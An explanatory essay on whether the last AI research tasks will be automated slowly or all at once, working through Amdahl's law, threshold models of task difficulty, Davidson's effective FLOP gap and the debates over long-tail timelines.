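# Whether the last AI research tasks will be automated slowly or all at once

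## Why the last few percent of research tasks matter so much

AI research is the work of improving AI systems inside the companies that develop them. It covers the ideas, code, experiments, data, evaluation, training runs and decisions that lead from one model to the next. People used to do nearly all of it, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now hand a growing part to AI systems. After a workshop on the subject, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) noted in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming. AP (2026), citing an analysis by an independent monitoring group, reported that by November 2026 Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

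How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on the tasks people still do. If AI does nine tenths of a project instantly, the last tenth still takes as long as before. Researchers disagree about how long people will keep doing that last tenth, or the last hundredth.

### The tasks that make up AI research

A rough list of what goes on inside a developer looks like this:

- coming up with ideas and choosing which are worth pursuing
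- designing experiments to test them
- writing code, both for experiments and for the systems that run them
- debugging
- collecting, cleaning and generating data
- building evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves
- managing training runs, which means watching for trouble and getting a run healthy again
- allocating computing power among competing projects

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a more careful inventory of research tasks. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entries are too broad to be much use for AI research, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with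 little or no human involvement.

Research tasks depend on one another. A good idea is of little use until someone has coded it, tested it at scale and worked it into a main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop. Because of this dependence, a formula about computers can also apply to a research organisation.

### Amdahl's law

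Gene Amdahl, then a computer designer at IBM, argued that sequential work limits how much parallel processors can speed up a computer (Amdahl, 1967). Many engineers at the time thought the single processor had reached its limits and that future progress would come from connecting many of them. Amdahl replied that about 40% of the instructions in real production runs were "housekeeping", or data management. These instructions seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not help. He thought special-purpose design might halve this share, but that it was highly improbable anyone could cut it to a third of its original size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. He concluded that effort spent on parallel hardware was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly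 as much.

*Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) illustrates the modern version of the law with an example. If a program spends 75% of its time in one function, and engineers make that function infinitely fast, the whole program runs at most four times as fast.

The general formula takes three steps. Let a research project take one unit of time when people do everything. AI takes over a share f of the work, the automated share, and does it a times as fast, so that part now takes f/a. People do the residual tasks, a share of 1 − f, at their old speed. The new total is (1 − f) + f/a, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

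S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

The blog post *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* has a cooking example that is useful for checking the formula. A recipe takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, so dinner takes 46 minutes instead of 60. Here f, the share of time spent chopping, is 0.25 and a, the speedup in chopping, is 15, which gives an overall speedup of 1.30. If chopping took no time at all, the overall speedup would be 1.33.

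As a grows, f/a shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). This is the Amdahl ceiling, the limit on the overall speedup however fast the automated part becomes.

| Automated share (f) | Speedup if a = 10 | Speedup if a = 100 | Amdahl ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

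Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the ceiling on the speedup, from 50 to 100, while going from 10% to 11% raises it only from 1.11 to 1.12. Both steps remove one week of human work from a project that used to take a hundred weeks. At 10%, 90 weeks of human work remain, so removing one makes little difference. At 98%, only two weeks remain, so removing one lets a team finish twice as many projects in a year. Each halving of the remaining share of human work doubles the ceiling, so going from 98% to 99% raises it by the same factor as going from 0% to 50%.

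The last few percent have as large an effect as the right-hand column shows only if AI is already extremely fast at everything else. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, going from 98% to 99% raises the speedup only from 8.5 to 9.2. The remaining tasks take up most of the time only when a is larger than f/(1 − f), which is 49 at 98%. At exactly 100%, there is no ceiling, and S equals a.

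The formula also assumes that research needs its ingredients in fixed proportions, so no amount of code can make up for a shortage of good decisions. If one kind of work can partly replace another, the limit is less strict. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list three things besides hard-to-automate tasks that could slow progress: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, and processes, such as long training runs, that take time whether people or AI manage them.

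### What "automated" can mean

People use "automated" for at least three situations, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. AI *can* do a task if some existing system would do it as well as the people who do it now. AI *does* the task if the company has handed it over. AI is *allowed to do it unsupervised* if nobody has to check or approve the result.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, Steve Newman raises the possibility that a company would take time to fully adopt models that outdo people at every research activity. He grants that this particular delay might be trivial inside a leading developer.

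The gap is wide for use without supervision. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. According to a later Anthropic figure cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Put naively into the formula, 80% gives a ceiling of 5 and 26% gives a ceiling of 1.35. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

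When AI performs a task and a person checks the result, the checking still counts as human work in the formula. If reviewing a piece of code takes a fifth of the time that writing it used to take, then f cannot exceed 80% for that task, however good the code is. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company.

The automated share f counts only work that AI now does without people, whatever the reason people are still involved in the rest. A researcher who has to approve a training run delays it just as long when a company rule requires the approval as when no AI could make the decision. The reason doesn't affect the ceiling, but it could greatly affect how long the ceiling lasts, because better models do not by themselves change a company rule.

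### Why the share depends on the counting

Suppose a company lists 60 research tasks and AI does 54 of them, or 90%. If someone decides that the other six are too coarse and splits each into three, AI does 54 of 72 tasks, or 75%. The apparent ceiling on the speedup falls from 10 to 4, though nothing at the company has changed. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over the pieces at very different times, and it made finer splits around tasks that call for research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. That rule is sensible for a watch list, but a bare count of the tasks gives extra weight to the areas Epoch AI split most finely.

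If tasks are weighted by time, the share of work left to automate doesn't depend on how they are divided, since splitting a ten-hour task still leaves ten hours of work. Newman's example uses this weighting. It has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI is superhuman at all but ten. Those ten still make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up by at most a factor of 100.

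Tasks must be weighted by the hours they took before AI, because AI changes how people spend their time. If AI speeds up 90% of the work (f) by a factor of 10 (a), the remaining tasks grow from 10% of working time to 53%. Weighting them by current hours would make their share look about five times as large as it was. Good figures for pre-AI hours are scarce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. In that case, 80% of the code is at most 40% of the work, and automating it would speed up research by at most a factor of about 1.7. A survey by METR (2026) asked respondents how they divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI in each.

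A harder problem is that AI changes what work people do. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Some of the extra code may be padding. In an early-2025 METR trial that Kwa cites, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Some of Anthropic's extra code is also code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples of such work at METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies among a project's tasks and reworking a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

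The automated share of research can vary widely depending on how it is measured. Suppose a researcher used to spend 50 hours on code and 50 on everything else, and AI now does all the coding and produces eight times as much code. Measured by the hours a person would have needed, coding accounts for 400 of 450 hours, so the automated share is 89%. Measured by how the researcher used to divide their time, it is 50%. The maximum speedup is 9x under the first measure and 2x under the second. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

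That seems too harsh, because f has a definite meaning if the old hours are used as fixed weights, and the formula needs some such number. But the old list of tasks will become a worse description of the work. AI systems working together may never need a memo summarising key takeaways, one of Epoch AI's examples of a task that could simply disappear, and new tasks will appear. A published claim that AI does 90% of research is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who drew up the list and how they weighted it. Even access to a company's records does not settle everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

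### What the curve leaves open

In AI 2027, the forecast that Newman criticised, AI multiplies the pace of research by 5, then 25, then 250, and eventually 2,000. If the tasks left to humans get no faster, the formula limits them to 20%, 4%, 0.4% and 0.05% of the work at those stages. Newman thought this left no room for the hard-to-automate activities that any real research organisation contains. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that the later milestones describe systems better than the best human researchers, so by definition no such activities remain to slow research down. Newman largely accepted the point. His remaining doubts were about how soon anyone would build such a system and how much the partly automated stages before it could speed up research.

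The curve shows the maximum speedup at each automated share, f, but not when a company will reach that share. Imagine two developers at which AI does 90% of the work today. One reaches 99% in six months and the other in fifteen years. Both pass through speedup ceilings of 10, 20, 50 and 100, but the first does so before most outsiders have noticed. How quickly f rises from there to full automation, the point at which removing all the human researchers would barely slow progress, depends on how much the remaining tasks differ in difficulty and how fast AI improves. Chan and colleagues concede that there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how strongly they would constrain progress.

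Amdahl had a version of the same puzzle in 1967. He wrote of the obstacles inside a single processor, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." But he immediately added that engineers had so far overcome each one in turn.

Some people expect a long tail, with the remaining tasks automated one by one over many years, because the tasks humans still do are unusually hard for AI. Others expect the remaining tasks to be automated almost together, because they all draw on the same general capability and a system good enough for one will be good enough for nearly all. A third group expects people to hand the work over gradually, task by task, and to finish soon after they begin the last stretch.

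## How the spread of task difficulty sets the calendar

How long it takes to automate the remaining tasks depends on how far AI still has to improve and how quickly it improves. A small mathematical model can separate these two factors. Its starting numbers are arbitrary, so it is an illustration and not a forecast.

### A model with thresholds

In the model, AI capability, c, rises over time, and each research task passes from people to AI when c reaches that task's capability threshold. The model measures c in years of progress at the all-human pace, the pace of a field in which people do all the work. Raising c by one therefore takes less than a year if AI speeds up research. The residual share, r = 1 − f, is the share of the work that people still do.

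Suppose people still do 10% of the work. The time it takes for their share to fall to 1% depends on how the remaining thresholds are spaced, and two spacings give very different times.

If the tail is exponential, r halves with each year of progress, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Getting from 10% to 1% takes 3.3 halvings, or 3.3 years of progress.

In a power-law tail, the residual share is r = 0.2/c, starting at c = 2. Halving r now requires doubling c, so the first halving takes two years of progress, the second four and the third eight. r reaches 1% at c = 20, after 18 years of progress.

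The two tails look much the same at first. After one year of progress, people do 5% of the work in the exponential tail and 6.7% in the power-law tail. Estimates of the automated share vary too much from one estimator to another to detect that difference. After three years, people do 1.25% of the work in the exponential tail, which limits the speedup to 80 times, and 4% in the power-law tail, which limits it to 25 times.

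### What feedback does to the tail

So far, research has kept to the human pace however much of it AI does. To let faster research raise capability sooner, write

dc/dt = (1/r)^β

Here 1/r is the Amdahl ceiling, and β (beta) sets how much of that possible speedup turns into faster progress. At β = 0 there is no feedback. At β = 1 all of the speedup goes into progress. At β = 0.5 the speedup is the square root of the ceiling, so with a ceiling of 100, research is only ten times as fast. Limited computing power has reduced the gain from two factors of ten to one.

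Turning the equation around gives dt = r^β dc, and adding up these small steps of time gives the total. For the exponential tail, let x be the years of progress since the start, so that r = 0.1 × 2^(−x):

- with β = 1, t = (0.1 − 0.01)/ln 2 = 0.13 years
- with β = 0.5, t = 2(√0.1 − √0.01)/ln 2 = 0.62 years

For the power-law tail, c runs from 2 to 20:

- with β = 1, t = 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 years
- with β = 0.5, t = 2√0.2 × (√20 − √2) = 2.7 years

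| Feedback | Exponential tail, 10% to 1% | Power-law tail, 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 3.3 years | 18 years |
| Half the gain lost (β = 0.5) | 7.5 months | 2.7 years |
| Full (β = 1) | 7 weeks | 5.5 months |

Feedback can shorten the time needed to automate a long tail of tasks. With full feedback, a year's worth of progress takes r years, where r is the share of the work people still do. That is about five weeks when r is 10% and under four days when it is 1%. The power-law tail still needs 18 years' worth of progress, but r averages only 2.6% over that period, so the progress takes less than six months.

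Two people can therefore agree on how hard the last tasks are to automate and still disagree on how long those tasks will take to automate. If one expects many years and the other expects a few months, they may disagree about β.

The shape of the tail matters again below 1%. With full feedback, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about five days with the exponential tail. It takes another 5.5 months with the power-law tail, which requires ten times as much progress at ten times the speed. With β = 0.5, the power-law tail takes 8.6 years, about three times as long as the previous stage. Research would by then be running at 10 to 30 times the human pace, so whether those years count as a delay depends on whether one cares about when the last person leaves or how fast research moves.

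### What the model leaves out

In the equation, AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI is instead ten times as fast as people at the tasks it has taken over, the times with full feedback rise from 7 weeks to 5.4 months for the exponential tail, and from 5.5 months to 2.2 years for the power-law tail. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the times are about 8 weeks and 7.6 months, respectively.

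It also leaves out diminishing returns. Later discoveries tend to take more effort than earlier ones, so a field run by people keeps up its pace partly by hiring. Suppose the research workforce normally has to grow by 20% a year to keep progress steady. The eighteenth year of progress takes about 22 times as much effort as the first. If AI compresses those years into months, there is no time to hire the extra people, so AI has to supply the extra effort. With full feedback and a fixed human workforce, the exponential tail takes about 8 weeks instead of 7, but the power-law tail takes 2.1 years instead of 5.5 months. Both corrections lengthen the power-law tail most, because it requires more progress.

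Some tasks may have no threshold, such as approvals that only people can legally give. If these make up 2% of the work, r stops falling at 2% and never reaches 1%.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such a model is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson asked how many years would pass between when AI could "readily" take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could take over the rest. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

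Davidson measured capability in effective compute rather than years of progress. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic.

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, though he thought anything from about 10 to about 100 million was plausible. In his central scenario, training AI to do 20% of tasks requires 10^32 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and training it to do all of them requires 10^36. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

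The full version of the model, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, draws the curve between these two points mechanically from the size of the gap, using a method he called "pretty hacky". Each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the one before. Four such increases have to cover 80% of all tasks, so the last must unlock more than 20%. If the curve keeps steepening to the end, the final 10% of tasks takes less than half an order of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of about three.

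That is the opposite of a long tail. Davidson chose this shape because recent tenfold increases seemed to have unlocked very few tasks, so he expected later ones to unlock more. But this reasoning supports the shape at the beginning of the curve and gives little evidence about the end. He also suspected that the size of the gap mattered most, and that other shapes would change the results only somewhat. This is reasonable for estimating the whole span from 20% to 100%, but it makes the model a poor guide to the last few percent, where the results depend almost entirely on the shape.

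### How long the crossing takes

Davidson converted effective compute into calendar time by estimating how fast developers would increase spending and how fast chips and algorithms would improve. Human investment alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross. A more detailed simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, raised the estimate to about 12 years. Letting AI help with software, hardware and the wider economy then reduced it to about five.

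For research tasks alone, the crossing in the *Takeoff speeds report*'s central scenario takes 12.5 years without help from AI and 5.5 years with it. Across five scenarios, AI's help made the crossing 1.5 to 3 times as fast. The effect was much larger in the threshold model, where full feedback shortened the exponential tail by a factor of 26 and the power-law tail by a factor of 39.

Most of the difference comes from the level of automation at which the timing starts. At 20% automation, the Amdahl ceiling is only 1.25, so AI can't speed things up much for a long while. Suppose thresholds are evenly spaced, so that r falls steadily from 80% to zero, and feedback is full. The average r is then 40%, so the crossing takes 40% of the time it otherwise would, a speedup of 2.5. Davidson's overall estimate was also about 2.5, although his simulation includes much more, such as limits on computing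 power and equipment.

With this even spacing, going from 90% automation to 100% takes less than 2% of the total time, or about a month out of five years. Nearly all of the time passes while people still do a large part of the work. A long tail of thresholds would make the last 10% take longer, but Davidson's curve doesn't have one.

He also ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. For research on software and hardware, the median time from 20% to 100% was 4.3 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 1.6 to 14.6 years. He then used his own judgment to adjust for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to use, and settled on a median of five years and a range of one to 25 years. His figures describe what AI could readily do, so a company that was slow to hand tasks over would take longer.

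### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

Davidson called the size of the gap very uncertain and the evidence for it weak. He weighed eight considerations and scored each from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed for AI that can do every task | sets an upper limit | 5 |
| What existing AI can do | limits how early the gap can begin | 3 |
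| Time a model needs to learn whether an attempt worked | more than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | more than 3, best guess 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | more than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size in different animals | best guess 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | best guess 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

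The evidence for a wide gap comes mostly from how unevenly AI performs. Lukas Finnveden projected how language models would do on a set of benchmarks as training grew. In his projection, the easiest benchmark passed 90% with about four or five orders of magnitude less training than the hardest. Davidson lowered this gap to three orders of magnitude to allow for more efficient training, then added two because paid work varies much more than a set of language tests. He also noted that AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II largely by trial and error, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-1, an early language model of similar size.

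Comparisons with brains suggest a narrow gap. Davidson found studies suggesting that a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Extrapolated a long way, this means a brain ten times as large would gain about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. A model ten times as large takes roughly a hundred times as much computation to train, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude in training computation. But the comparison puts all ability on a single scale, and machines have been far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. Davidson pointed out, for example, that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

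His argument about automating part of a job is more interesting for the last few percent of tasks. Suppose there are 100 small tasks, each job consists of 90 of them, and AI is so awkward to fit into a job that a company can't use it until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, companies will begin automating nearly all jobs at about the same time and finish soon afterwards. The tasks may vary widely in difficulty, but little changes in the workplace until AI can do most of them. AI research fits this model less well, because developers have already handed a lot of coding to AI while people still do the rest of the work.

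### Criticism of the gap

The sharpest criticism of these estimates is in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, where an unnamed reviewer of the draft rated the evidence for the gap as a high-severity problem. The gap is supposed to be the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI. Progress within one field, such as going from amateur to champion at Go, doesn't measure that distance, because AI had already passed the best people in some fields before it had made any real progress in others.

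The reviewer also objected to how Davidson combined the evidence. Several of his figures are lower bounds, which it makes no sense to average. If one argument shows that a gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the gap is at least five. Some differences could also add up. If language tasks differ among themselves by four orders of magnitude, and tasks learned by trial and error need another four, the whole gap could exceed eight.

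This criticism seems right, and it supports a gap wider than 10,000. But the reviewer expected a slower crossing only if progress followed the model's smooth path. They thought there was a good chance that some new algorithmic trick would get AI to full automation much sooner than the model allowed. In a separate review, Kannegieter gave five arguments for later median dates.

Another objection is that the thresholds are not fixed. Davidson conceded that automating one task can make neighbouring tasks easier to automate, because it forces people to standardise the work around it. He thought that accounting for this would make both very fast and very slow crossings less likely. A slow crossing would leave time for earlier automation to lower the remaining thresholds, while a very fast one would have to happen without that effect.

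Developers can also get more out of a model by giving it longer to think, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Davidson estimated that this could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, which is a large part of a four-order gap. Including it in his forecasting model made his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. The reviewer read a draft with this option switched off and wanted it on, arguing that the results were very sensitive to it and that developers would surely do it.

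### Later versions and the gap today

The model's outputs have shifted a little between versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, gives a median of 3.6 years for the crossing in the general economy, compared with 2.9 in Davidson's 2023 summary. A later model, *GATE* (2025), also ties computing power to a growing set of tasks that AI can perform, and models the economy more fully. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thought it better showed how companies would earn money from automation and spend it on more chip factories. Epoch AI warns that GATE is useful for broad patterns but much less reliable for numerical predictions.

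Events have cast more doubt on Davidson's starting point than these models have. He placed 20% automation of the economy at about 30 million times the effective compute of the largest training run of the time, and expected research to be somewhat easier to automate. If effective compute had grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, as he first expected, developers would have needed about a decade to reach that level. Yet by August 2026, according to Anthropic, 26% of its research work was already being done with only high-level human supervision. This figure covers one company and work that still involves some supervision, so it is not quite what Davidson was measuring. Even so, it suggests that he put the 20% threshold for AI research too high, unless effective compute has grown far faster than he expected.

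There are two ways to correct for this, with opposite effects on the time remaining. All the thresholds may be lower than Davidson thought. His own estimate of the gap falls to two or three orders of magnitude if full automation needs only 10^30 FLOP, because the end point can't be far above what AI can already do. Or he may have been wrong only about the easier tasks, in which case the hardest thresholds stay where he put them and the gap is more than four orders of magnitude.

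## The case for a long tail of stubborn tasks

People who expect a long tail tend to favour the second correction. AI has taken over the easier research tasks sooner than Davidson expected, but they think this is weak evidence of when it will manage the hardest ones. They base this partly on what AI research involves and partly on how AI systems learn.

### Newman's bet

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argued that AI research includes far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. His list also includes safety evaluations and "vibe checks", which are informal trials of how a model comes across. He expected the list to grow. Each new field, such as legal analysis or business planning, may need its own way of generating practice data and grading answers, probably with help from experts. If nobody can reliably grade the answers, it is hard to see how a company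 could improve them quickly, however fast it moves elsewhere.

AI research involves so many different activities that some will surely be harder for AI than others, and AI 2027's speedups leave almost no room for the harder ones. The largest speedup leaves people about one hour of work in a 2,000-hour working year. Newman called this "pricing to perfection". He pointed out that Amdahl's law often starts to matter when someone tries to make a system just twice as fast. AI 2027 had argued that better choices of experiment could make up for slow implementation. Newman doubted that this would work for every bottleneck, and he thought choosing good experiments was an advanced skill that AI would learn late.

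He also distrusted the evidence behind the forecast, which came mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of tidy, self-contained problems in software and machine learning. Tasks that are easy to turn into a benchmark are probably also easy to train on, so developers end up measuring AI on what it does best. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour short, cheap tasks with precise specifications and automatic grading. They add that this can make AI look either better or worse than it is in use.

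In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman withdrew part of his argument after Greenblatt persuaded him that AI 2027's later milestones by definition leave no tasks for humans. But a "superhuman AI researcher" that must beat people at nearly everything has to be built without the help of such a system. Newman had already said in the comments that 1.5 to 10 years of unassisted human work was too short for the step from a superhuman coder to a researcher that broad. He now thought the disagreement was largely about how fast AI improves at "messy" tasks and tasks without easily verifiable rewards. In terms of the threshold model, his argument had shifted from the speedup at a given human share to how long that share would take to fall.

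Newman also proposed a test. If AI gives at least modest help with a steadily widening range of research tasks, the obstacles he described are not holding progress back. If it gives strong help with only a fixed set of tasks, or still needs as much supervision as before, the forecast was too optimistic. The evidence on supervision counts against him, since the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose steeply during 2026. However, that share does not measure how many kinds of task AI helps with, which is the other half of his test.

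### Erdil and the three medians

The fullest discussion of the long-tail view predates AI 2027. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, spent three hours debating in writing when AI would be able to replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2037 and 2065.

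Erdil's figure partly reflected his doubt about forecasting. He gave a 50% chance that models like Davidson's captured most of what mattered, and said that if he fully believed them he would roughly agree with Cotra. If they were missing something important, he saw no other clear route and defaulted to much longer times. He gave a one-third chance of more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance of more than 175.

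He expected AI in the early 2030s to be very good at some things while failing bizarrely at others, much as GPT-4 could write code but reportedly couldn't play a competent game of noughts and crosses. In research, such systems might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code that ran too slowly, or have poor intuitions about which directions were promising. People would fix these faults through decades of ordinary engineering.

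He attributed many of these faults to weak transfer, meaning that AI did not carry what it had learned over to unfamiliar problems. Cotra compared this with humans, whose brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can run companies. The debaters agreed on an experiment that would train a system to pick up new video games, using only platform games, puzzle adventures and the like, and then give it its first shooting game. Erdil said he would move his forecast substantially earlier if the system became decent within about an hour of play.

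Cotra also expected transfer to stay weak, but she didn't think automating AI research required it, because a developer could train a highly specialised AI directly on machine-learning engineering. She thought this might leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", and she gave a 15% chance to Erdil's median scenario or something slower.

None of the three median forecast dates has passed yet, but Erdil's milestones arrived much earlier than he expected. He expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year after ten years, and AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion, and AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies' systems had achieved perfect Olympiad scores. About a year after the debate, Cotra wrote that her own forecast had shortened considerably,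 mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected.

Erdil also changed his forecast. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for automating all remote work, a stricter standard than 99%, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely. If the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA kept growing at its average exponential rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it usually does in industries growing so fast, so he settled on a median of 20.

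This is a forecast about the whole economy, and it applies to AI research only because Erdil doubted that research would be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Describing research jobs as coding plus reasoning about results leaves out much of what they involve. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and classes only six as pure abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. Much of the rest is laboratory work, which AI researchers don't do, but they also have to coordinate with colleagues and keep a complicated project coherent for months. The essay predicts that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Research hasn't been fully automated, so the prediction could still come true, but AI developers' own research now looks like one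 of the first kinds of work to be automated.

Erdil also observed that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the agentic tasks of early 2025, such as searching the web and writing a report. AI's advantage may be smallest on the tasks it has learned most recently. Suppose AI does 90% of research a thousand times as fast as people, and the last 10% to be automated only five times as fast. Research would then be 48 times as fast, even with no tasks left for humans.

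### Tidy work and open-ended work

By 2026, some of the faults Erdil had listed had begun to look harder to fix than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Newman was on the team that ran the study.

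The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and both graders rejected them without hesitation. The agents had proposed directions similar to those the human authors took, but abandoned them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

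The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. The team disagreed about whether the agents didn't act on the criticism well because they lacked creativity or because they tended to get locked into an early view.

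Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the broader claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also announced a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their scepticism is not about AI in general.

The two papers are good evidence of a gap, but they are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. AI-written papers have also passed ordinary peer review, including one at the main ACL conference in 2025 with some human help on the manuscript, although Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review too erratic to be strong evidence. The failures may be partly due to the software that runs the model, since a better framework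 could help it keep to a schedule and decide when to start again. A repeat of one experiment with a different model and framework failed in nearly all the same ways. However, newer models have already replaced both Claude Opus 4.8, used in the main runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, used in the repeat.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is *growing*. A single round of tests can't show a trend, and hardly anyone had measured open-ended research this way before. Open-ended ability might be falling further behind, or it might be following the same path a few model generations later, in which case the tail would be short. The team plans to repeat the test on each new generation, which would help distinguish these two possibilities.

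It is also unclear how much open-ended research a developer needs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay from AI as Normal Technology, says quick progress is likely on goals that are easy to measure, such as making existing systems more efficient, but that this alone probably won't lead to explosive progress. If it did, people could keep doing the stubborn tasks for years without slowing research much.

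### Why a task might stay hard

There would be a long tail if some tasks remained unautomated while AI improved at the tasks around them. There are four main reasons this might happen, and they don't all lead to the same kind of tail.

The obstacle Newman ended up stressing is slow or unclear feedback. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt a task, scoring the result and strengthening whatever led to a good score. A programming problem with a one-minute test can produce half a million scores a year on one machine, while a research direction that takes three months to judge produces four. Running a thousand directions at once gives 4,000 scores, but each direction needs its own computing power. Each score is also less informative, because a three-month project contains hundreds of decisions and the outcome doesn't show which of them mattered. And if the grader can't recognise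 good research, training will strengthen the wrong behaviour.

Kokotajlo thought developers could get around most of this by training mainly on short tasks and adding a small number of long ones. In *AI Timelines* he suggested that 100 million or fewer examples, each lasting a million seconds, would probably be enough. A million seconds is about 12 days, so that is up to three million years of experience. AI can get through that much experience quickly if the time is spent thinking, but not if it is spent waiting for training runs to finish. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied to Newman that months-long coding projects also lack clear intermediate feedback, so coding may not be automated much earlier than the rest.

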